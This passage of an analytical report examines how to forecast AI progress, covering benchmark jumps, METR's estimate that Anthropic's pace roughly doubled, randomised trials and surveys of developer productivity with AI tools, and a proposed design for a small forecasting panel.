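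An apparent jump may be steady progress that was released or tested infrequently. If time horizons double every four months, a programmer who tries coding agents once a year will find horizons eight times as long each time. A change in how often developers release models can have a similar effect. Suppose progress is steady at 14 index points a year. If developers set a new record every six months, the current record is three months old on average and lags about 3.5 points behind what they could have released. If they set one every month, the lag is about 0.6 points. Switching from six-month to monthly releases therefore raises the average record by about three points without any change in the research.

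A score can also rise sharply because it follows an S-shaped curve. Equal gains in ability add few percentage points when the score is near 0% or 100%, and many when it is near 50%.

The other two causes are changes in the trend itself. A one-off gain, for example from a much larger model, raises the trend line without changing its slope. A lasting increase in pace makes the line steeper. The table compares a one-off gain of six points with a doubling of the pace from 14 index points a year to 28.

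| Months later | Points gained, no change | One-off gain of 6 points | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| 18 | 21 | 27 | 42 |

A forecaster could not tell the last two columns apart at five months. By 18 months they differ by 15 points, or about three doublings of the time horizon, so picking the wrong one would put the forecast horizon off by a factor of about eight.

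A change of pace can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a scenario in which reinforcement learning speeds up progress for two years, after which the old seven-month doubling time returns. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as if the seven-month pace had continued throughout. The post forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, when this training would use so much of developers' computing power that they could no longer expand it quickly. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a return to seven, but a trend fitted across many releases responds slowly to the latest few.

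### How smooth gains become sudden usefulness

Suppose an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row to finish a task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 8% of its attempts (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 61%. On a five-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 77% to 95%. People who ask a model short questions may therefore hardly notice a new release that makes a large difference to people who give it long tasks.

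The benefit to the user can change even more abruptly than the success rate. Suppose the task takes a programmer four hours. Briefing the agent and checking its work takes her an hour and a half, and if the agent fails, she has to do the task herself. The agent makes half as many errors in each successive row below.

| Errors per step | Success on 50 steps | Programmer's time saved per task |
|---|---|---|
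| 5% | 8% | −1.2 hours |
| 2.5% | 28% | −0.4 hours |
| 1.25% | 53% | 0.6 hours |
| 0.625% | 73% | 1.4 hours |

The agent improves at the same rate throughout, but between the second row and the third it goes from wasting her time to saving it. If she tried it at those two points, she could truthfully report that it had suddenly started to work. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, and their errors tend to cluster on particular tasks, so these figures illustrate the effect and don't predict any agent's success rate.

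### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

This rise does not require a change of pace. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1. If the logarithm of the odds had risen by the same amount every month, the scores would have been as follows:

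| Months after launch | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 89% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

These values are calculated and leave out the records that models set in between. A month of progress adds about two percentage points at the start and twelve when the score reaches 50%. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, close to its usual pace. Astra is stronger in mathematics than in other fields, so some of its success on this test probably reflects a real gain specific to mathematics.

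The first and last scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had rejected every correct answer, the best early model would have scored about 9% on the remaining problems. That adjustment would shrink the rise in log odds by less than a tenth. The errors would have affected the final score much more, because a model giving only correct answers could have scored at most 58% on the old set. A forecaster could therefore have predicted models' mathematical ability correctly and still been wrong about their scores on the original set.

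*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because they couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed much of the suddenness to the scoring rules. In arithmetic, for example, exact-match scoring fails a long answer with one wrong digit. With partial credit, the same family of models improved smoothly. Partial-credit scores are therefore useful to a forecaster while the pass rate is still near zero, but the jump is still real for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

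### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's time horizon is not capped at 100%, so the S-shaped curve of a capped score cannot explain a jump in it. METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at 719 minutes. Over those 73 days, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to 406 minutes, and an 89-day doubling time would have raised it to 565. The result exceeded both, which could suggest that the faster trend is right or even too slow.

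The horizon rose by 1.17 doublings, compared with 0.34 expected on the slow trend and 0.82 on the fast one. The slow trend therefore underestimated the rise by 0.83 doublings and the fast one by 0.35.

How much those misses matter depends on the measurement error. METR's 95% intervals were 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between the two horizons is about one doubling. If the errors are also normally distributed, the probability of a miss is proportional to exp(−m²/2), where m is the miss divided by the typical error. That expression equals 0.71 for the slow trend and 0.94 for the fast one. Someone who began with even odds should now give the fast trend a probability of 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.71), or about 57%.

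The 320-minute figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction, while the 719-minute figure follows it. If the correction cut the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the probability of the fast trend would be 61%, which is still weak evidence.

Halving the measurement error would raise the 57% to 75%. Waiting a year would help more, because the two trends differ by only half a doubling over 73 days but by 2.4 doublings over a year. A result exactly on the fast trend after a year would raise the probability of that trend from 50% to about 95%, even with a measurement error of one doubling.

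The calculation also ignores that Opus 4.6 drew attention because its result was so high. If METR measured three equally capable models with a typical error of one doubling, the highest of the three estimates would on average be about 1.8 times too high. One sign of such a chance overestimate is that other measures of the same model don't jump. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. Both comments date from the release of Opus 4.6. METR's November results have since supported the fast trend much more strongly than this one pair of models could.

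### Epoch's test for a break in the trend

Testing for a change of pace requires many models. In Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Using two lines allows for both a jump and a change in slope. Epoch found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

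To check whether a few models determined the result, Epoch repeated its comparison of curves many times, leaving out one observation or a block of days each time. A curve stayed on the list of best fits if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the repetitions. Epoch calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test. Several accelerating curves stayed on the list, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

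The analysis also cannot identify the cause, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and the computing power used to answer each question grew. Epoch uses "reasoning" as a label for all three changes.

Epoch published its findings about 19 months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Anyone making a one-year forecast in late 2024 had to decide whether the pace had changed long before a test like this could help. Epoch's comparison of reasoning and other models also doesn't show whether progress sped up again in 2026, which METR went to Anthropic to find out.

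### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined data on computing power, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

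METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

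The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which would leave almost no jump to explain. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

In another check, METR included models from all developers, and the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and suggest a smaller speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with those companies could be misleading and the estimate of 1.9 times would largely hold.

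METR's overall judgement of about twice the earlier pace therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR cut a full report of about 100 pages down to the public version. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason, but the public must still take METR's word for the most important evidence, and METR's own team did not fully agree on how to interpret it.

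Anthropic's public statements had been a poor substitute for this access. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. An outside reader could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

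### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup is subjective and applies only to October 2026. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, this share means that AI adds 0.8 of the old pace and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this estimate partly by elimination. It had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration difficult without remarkably fast growth in some other input. It is confident that growth in training compute did not accelerate. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, although METR gives little weight to staff's own productivity figures. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas.

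Other evidence points to causes besides AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third names a "favored interpretation" that the public report describes only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is therefore much less certain than the finding that Anthropic sped up.

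Higher spending may also explain some of the speed-up. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites results from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that a large part of it came from Anthropic increasing its spending and other resources more quickly. They did not determine how much of it AI caused. Their analysis doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster expansion of training compute, because money also pays for researchers, training data and experiments. A forecaster who expects that spending to level off should expect some of the speed-up to fade.

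### Catching up with OpenAI

The most interesting alternative is that Anthropic had the same speed-up as OpenAI, but later. nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, after METR's assessment appeared. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't roughly double until late 2025. Each company sped up only once. If a new cause had added to the first in 2025, one might expect some company to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace. The second break could therefore be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic, without help from AI agents.

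Growth in an industry total can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total's annual growth rises towards tenfold. Suppose the two companies start with 90% and 10% of the revenue, and keep growing at 3.5 times and ten times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third.

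Whether Anthropic's pace will last may depend on how it caught up. Naam writes that much of its acceleration came from closing a gap with the leaders. If the company was copying methods that others had already found, it should slow down after overtaking them. On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic started at a slightly faster pace than OpenAI, doubled it, and is now moving faster, so that pace could continue now that it leads. Both accounts imply that the jump itself is no reason to expect a third speed-up.

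METR itself warns, as Infobae notes, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR and nostalgebraist both allow for a large non-AI cause in late 2025. They disagree mainly about what has kept the pace high since then, and most of the evidence that might settle this is redacted.

### A single step at Mythos

METR found that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more likely. The public models alone could be explained by a one-off gain with Claude Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could use it, so that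 a long wait before public release would not distort the trend. If there had been only a one-off gain, scores should have gone back to rising at the old rate from a higher starting point. They rose faster than that, and Zvi agrees that a single jump does not explain the results once these models are included.

A jump combined with a smaller increase in pace remains possible. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart under several assumptions, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. In that case, METR's figure of 1.9 is too high because it includes part of a one-off gain. The refit is informal and has large error bars, but its argument about timing is sound. Mythos cannot have caused an acceleration that begins on the day it became available, because researchers need time to learn how to use a better model and training its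 successor takes months. If its effect started ten weeks later, the later slope would be 1.69 times the earlier one.

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. Such a gradual increase would fit AI assistance better than one late change of method does. However, two of the unreleased models appear to be versions of public ones, separated from them by only about three weeks of progress, so the chart contains fewer independent points than it seems to.

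Epoch's scores for public models provide a rough check that does not depend on Anthropic's data. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rise of about 27 points a year, roughly twice the industry's trend since 2024. If the second score is as uncertain as the first, the 90% range is about 17 to 39 points a year, and a change of edition may account for some of the rise. Two scores are also too few to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend.

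The next few releases could show whether November's score marked a lasting change of pace. The earlier projections put the record on 30 June 2027 at 177 points if that score was mostly luck, and at 183 if it was a real but one-off gain or if Anthropic slows down now that it leads. If Anthropic keeps up 27 points a year, the record will reach 191 by then. A result near 191 would make a lasting change much more likely, but either AI assistance or nostalgebraist's account of a late change in training could explain it.

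## Learning from the people who use the tools

Developers start using a new model the day it comes out, often weeks before METR or Epoch can add it to a trend. Users are well placed to say which work they now hand over to it, but they can be badly wrong about how much time it saves them.

### What users notice first

A pass rate leaves out the time it takes to explain a task to an agent, watch it work and repair the result, which users notice straight away. Dubach, in a blog post on coding tools and productivity, cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 66% of developers named output that was "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. Favourable views of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%, although the best models were improving quickly. General approval is therefore a poor measure of capability. The specific complaint is more useful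 because it shows what has to improve before people can stop checking everything.

OpenAI's researchers had a similar complaint in late 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. The same researchers could test experimental tools in one day instead of several. Both observations help a forecaster because building prototypes quickly and producing dependable finished work are different capabilities that may not improve together.

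Practitioners can also notice contributions that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two of its models came from. Those who worked on pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model. A few interviews aren't enough to measure a trend, but they suggest which kind of work might change next.

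The tasks people delegate to a model are usually better evidence of its capability than what they say about it, because they lose time when it fails. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used agents only sparingly in January 2026 and daily by mid-August. Over the same period, researchers asked fewer questions on an internal help channel, and one team reportedly closed its staffed support sessions. OpenAI thinks agents now do much of this troubleshooting.

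The amount of agent use is harder to interpret. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. Usage is growing far faster than any measure of capability in this field, so much of the growth must come from people running more agents, for longer and on more kinds of work. Usage also responds to incentives. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, Amazon had a leaderboard of token use but dropped it. Anyone who wants to rank high on such a leaderboard can run agents on unnecessary work.

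### First reactions to a release

In November 2026, Zvi described feedback on Google's Gemini Neon as "remarkably positive" before he had assessed the model himself. That month, early users of GPT-6.2 Astra mostly complained. Such reactions are worth recording, but the share of favourable posts is a poor measure of the share of satisfied users.

Suppose 1,000 developers try a new model: 100 are impressed, 100 are disappointed and 800 notice no difference. If 20% of the impressed, 10% of the disappointed and 1% of the rest write about it, there will be 20 favourable posts, 10 unfavourable ones and 8 neutral ones. More than half the posts will be favourable, even though only one in ten developers was impressed.

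People also like to try a new model on tasks the old one failed, which favours the new model even if it is no better. Suppose both models succeed at a task in 40% of attempts. Of the users who saw the old model fail once, 40% will see the new one succeed, and many will credit the release, although rerunning the old model would have worked just as often.

First impressions can also be too harsh, since people need time to learn what a model does well and how to instruct it. A forecaster can keep the reports that include the task, the number of attempts and the previous model's result, then ask those users again after about six weeks. If they have gone back to the old model, that is stronger evidence than what they wrote on the first day.

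### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that compared developers' impressions with measured times. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average.

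For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. This order prevented the tool from influencing which tasks entered the comparison. When AI was allowed, developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they expected no help from it. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own working times.

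The results are easiest to compare for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The 95% interval for the measured result is 102 to 139 minutes. The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. Even after months of using the tools, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

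These figures describe early 2025 and an unusually difficult setting for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They also warned that the result did not rule out gains in other settings or from later models.

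The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant today than the slowdown, though nobody has established how large such errors are now. METR knows of no other study that compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people and the same quantity. Dividing every later self-report by 1.5 would assume that people still misjudge by as much as those 16 developers did with older tools.

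### The repeat that developers avoided

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

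METR considers even these figures unreliable, because an increasing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. As a result, the study was missing the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. METR still had 57 participants, so The Next Web goes too far in reporting that developers' refusal made the repeat impossible.

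A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 4% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. If she submits only the seven, the trial will show a saving of 4%, when the saving on all ten would be 27%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The size of the error is unknown, partly because developers held back tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations could be. Developers who refuse to work without AI probably expect it to help, but their refusal is poor evidence of how much it does. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

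Other problems affected the tasks METR did collect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest tasks assigned without AI, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. Developers also struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some produced better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the reported times did not always cover the same amount of work.

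### Accounts from the winter of 2025–26

The second trial also produced some of the clearest first-hand accounts of how coding agents had changed developers' habits by the winter of 2025–26. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much by hand, and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!"

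The first account is the most useful to a forecaster because it describes a kind of task, two times that someone could check, and a change in behaviour. But it is one person's estimate, and it covers the tasks on which AI helped him most.

Other records suggest that people took up agents over most of a year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still the company's default AI tool for work through August 2025, months after it released Codex. In METR's spring 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents had used agents for an average of seven months, which puts the average start around August or September 2025. Willison (2026) later called 2026 the year that "agentic engineering really took off" at OpenAI, as it had for nearly everyone else he knew of.

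The winter accounts are therefore good evidence that agents had become worth using for some developers, but weak evidence that the models suddenly improved. A steadily improving agent can seem to start working suddenly, as in the earlier example of the four-hour task, and the date differs between developers.

### What laboratory staff report

Employees of AI companies use models that the public does not have yet, so forecasters pay particular attention to them. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express gives this figure as an average, while Infobae describes it as the upper end of the answers. An average seems more likely, because The Indian Express compares it with a figure half as high for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

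If people always exaggerated by the same factor, the exaggeration wouldn't affect that doubling. But people who get a better agent also change which tasks they do, so the factor probably changes too. METR gave the polls very little weight. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepts that AI is speeding up research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much".

OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the sample at 101 people in the research division.

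The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If a team of ten would give up at most four people, then six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, and the uplift is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. If agents made each person 12 times as productive, one person with agents would outproduce ten without, and the team should be willing to give up more than 90% of its staff. Part of the gap between the two companies may be real, since nobody asked both companies' staff the same question, but its size suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

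The conversion assumes that output rises in proportion to staff, which is doubtful. Small teams spend less time coordinating, so a team of ten that lost four people might lose less than 40% of its output, and the implied uplift would be lower than 1.7. But people may refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, which would make the estimate too low. The answers may also be unreliable because the trade was hypothetical.

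In a third question, OpenAI researchers chose between the newest internal model and a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest model. This shows which option they preferred but not how strongly. The result would have been the same whether those 27 slightly preferred the model or would never work without it, so the near-unanimity doesn't make this stronger evidence than the headcount answer.

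### Asking about value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It asked about value separately, with questions such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. The medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

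METR had expected the gain in speed to be higher than the gain in value, because AI encourages people to do work that would not otherwise be worth their time. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week with an agent on work that would have taken her 120 hours alone. She is three times as fast. But 60 of those 120 hours would have gone to dashboards and extra charts that she would never have made by hand, and her team values these at a fifth as much per hour as her other work. Her week is then worth 60 + 12, or 72, hours of her old work, so she produces 1.8 times as much value as before.

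Even the value answers may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could view public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

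The respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to ask the same people again, which would make it possible to check the 2027 forecast against what they report then. Both figures would be self-reports, but comparing them would at least show whether people expect more uplift than they later report.

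METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which METR considers weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. An employee's offer is also a poor measure of the value of the work, because most of that value goes to the employer.

### What output counts add

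Counting finished work avoids asking people what would have happened without AI. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that AI was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

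A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much activity, and a 30% rise means 1.3 times as many releases. At the top of the range, developers therefore did about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra coding may have gone into better or larger releases. Some may also have produced code that nobody used, or been delayed in testing and review.

The number of pull requests can rise without more work getting done. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may lead people to split one change into several pull requests, or to write longer code that does the same thing. Earlier field studies have this weakness because they counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, and they found increases of 14% to 51%. METR's trials avoided it by fixing the list of tasks before deciding whether the developer could use AI.

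### Why the figures differ

The figures below are all multiples of what people do without AI, but they measure different things, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

| Group | Quantity | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Measured speed on listed tasks | 0.84 |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | Measured speed on listed tasks | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, in the second trial | Measured speed on listed tasks | 1.04 |
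| 349 technical workers, spring 2026 | Own estimate of value | 1.4 to 2 |
| The same 349 | Own estimate of speed | 3 |
| 101 OpenAI staff, autumn 2026 | Headcount they would trade, converted | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Own estimate of productivity | About 12 |
| 802 developers | Pull requests | 2.09 |
| Developers in the study by Demirer and colleagues | Coding activity | Up to 2.8 |
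| The same developers | Releases | 1.3 |

The choice of tasks biases trials and self-reports in opposite directions. People give agents the tasks that agents do best. In METR's second trial, developers withheld many of those tasks, which lowered the measured gain. Poll respondents probably think of those same tasks first, which raises the reported gain. Results as far apart as 1.04 in a trial and 12 in a poll could therefore come from the same people using the same tools.

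New work adds more to measured activity than to value. The researcher's dashboards would count fully toward her speed and her number of pull requests, but her team would notice little difference.

Time saved on coding also has a limited effect on a developer's week. Dubach cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers, in which the median developer spent 52 minutes a day writing code, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI made only this part ten times as fast, the week's work would take 90% as long, an uplift of 1.11. The uplift can be higher because agents now do much more than write code, but someone who judges a tool only by how fast it writes code could honestly report an uplift of ten.

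Enthusiasm after a launch affects developers' opinions most and the software they release least, because a developer can form an opinion in an afternoon but takes weeks or months to finish software. A forecaster who compares opinions from October with software released in June would confuse a difference in timing with a difference in measurement.

The value estimates and the trials are the most relevant rows for forecasting what one developer will get done, while releases are more relevant for forecasting how much software companies will ship. None of these is enough to answer a question about a benchmark, although a new kind of delegated work can suggest which tasks the next benchmark should contain.

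### Running a small panel

A forecaster with access to a dozen developers can avoid many of these problems by asking the same people to do comparable tasks every quarter. METR's suggestions for future studies include fixed tasks, more intensive experiments and careful survey questions. The design below combines these and doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

1. Recruit 12 developers for a year, including some who dislike the tools. Prepare 36 tasks that take one to three hours each, from private code so that developers of AI models cannot have trained on the solutions. Each task starts from a saved copy of the code and has written conditions for acceptance.
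2. Hold four rounds on fixed dates, so that excitement about a launch does not decide when people answer. Each developer does three tasks per round and never repeats one. With rotation, the panel completes all 36 tasks in every round.
3. For each task, flip a coin between the best agent available now and the best one from three months earlier, for as long as both remain on sale. This measures the change between tools, which is what the forecaster needs. It also separates better tools from developers' growing skill, because the same people use both agents in the same weeks.
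4. Before starting, the developer writes down the expected number of minutes and the chance that the agent's first submission will pass.
5. A timer records the developer's own working time and the total elapsed time separately, so that an agent running in the background does not count as work. Another developer, who does not know which agent was used, checks the result. Time spent on corrections counts, and abandoned tasks stay in the data with a fixed maximum time.

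A forecaster can compare each developer's predictions with logged times to calculate a correction for that developer. Suppose someone predicts that three tasks will take 40, 60 and 50 minutes, and they take 60, 75 and 80. The ratios of actual to predicted time are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.6, with a geometric mean of 1.44. If that ratio is similar in the next round, the forecaster can multiply this developer's later predictions by about 1.4. If it changes a lot, the predictions deserve little weight.

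A panel this small can detect only large changes in speed. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval of about 17% on either side of its central estimate. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of tasks, so an estimate from 36 tasks with similar variation would be uncertain by a factor of roughly 1.5 either way. A new agent that saved a fifth of the time would probably go unnoticed in one round. Combining all four rounds would reduce the uncertainty in the average quarterly change to a factor of about 1.2, though the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because the rounds reuse the same people and tasks.

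Questions about delegation may therefore reveal a change earlier than the timer does. They should ask about events that the developer can look up:

- Which task did you give an agent this week that you would have done yourself three months ago?
- Which kind of task did you stop giving it, and what went wrong?
- What was the longest run that you left alone before checking the result?
- Of the last ten tasks you handed over, how many results did you use without major changes?
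- How much of the agent's code did you read before accepting it?

The last two questions need to be asked together. If a developer starts accepting nine results out of ten instead of six, the agent may have become more reliable, or the developer may have stopped reading the code. The panel can tell which by having a colleague check a random sample of the accepted work for faults a month later.

At the end of each round, the developers also predict their answers for the next one. After a year, the forecaster can see which developers anticipated changes in their own work rather than just being enthusiastic. Twelve people from one company may still differ from developers elsewhere, so a second panel at a different kind of company would be more informative than doubling the size of the first.

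## Comparing test results with real work

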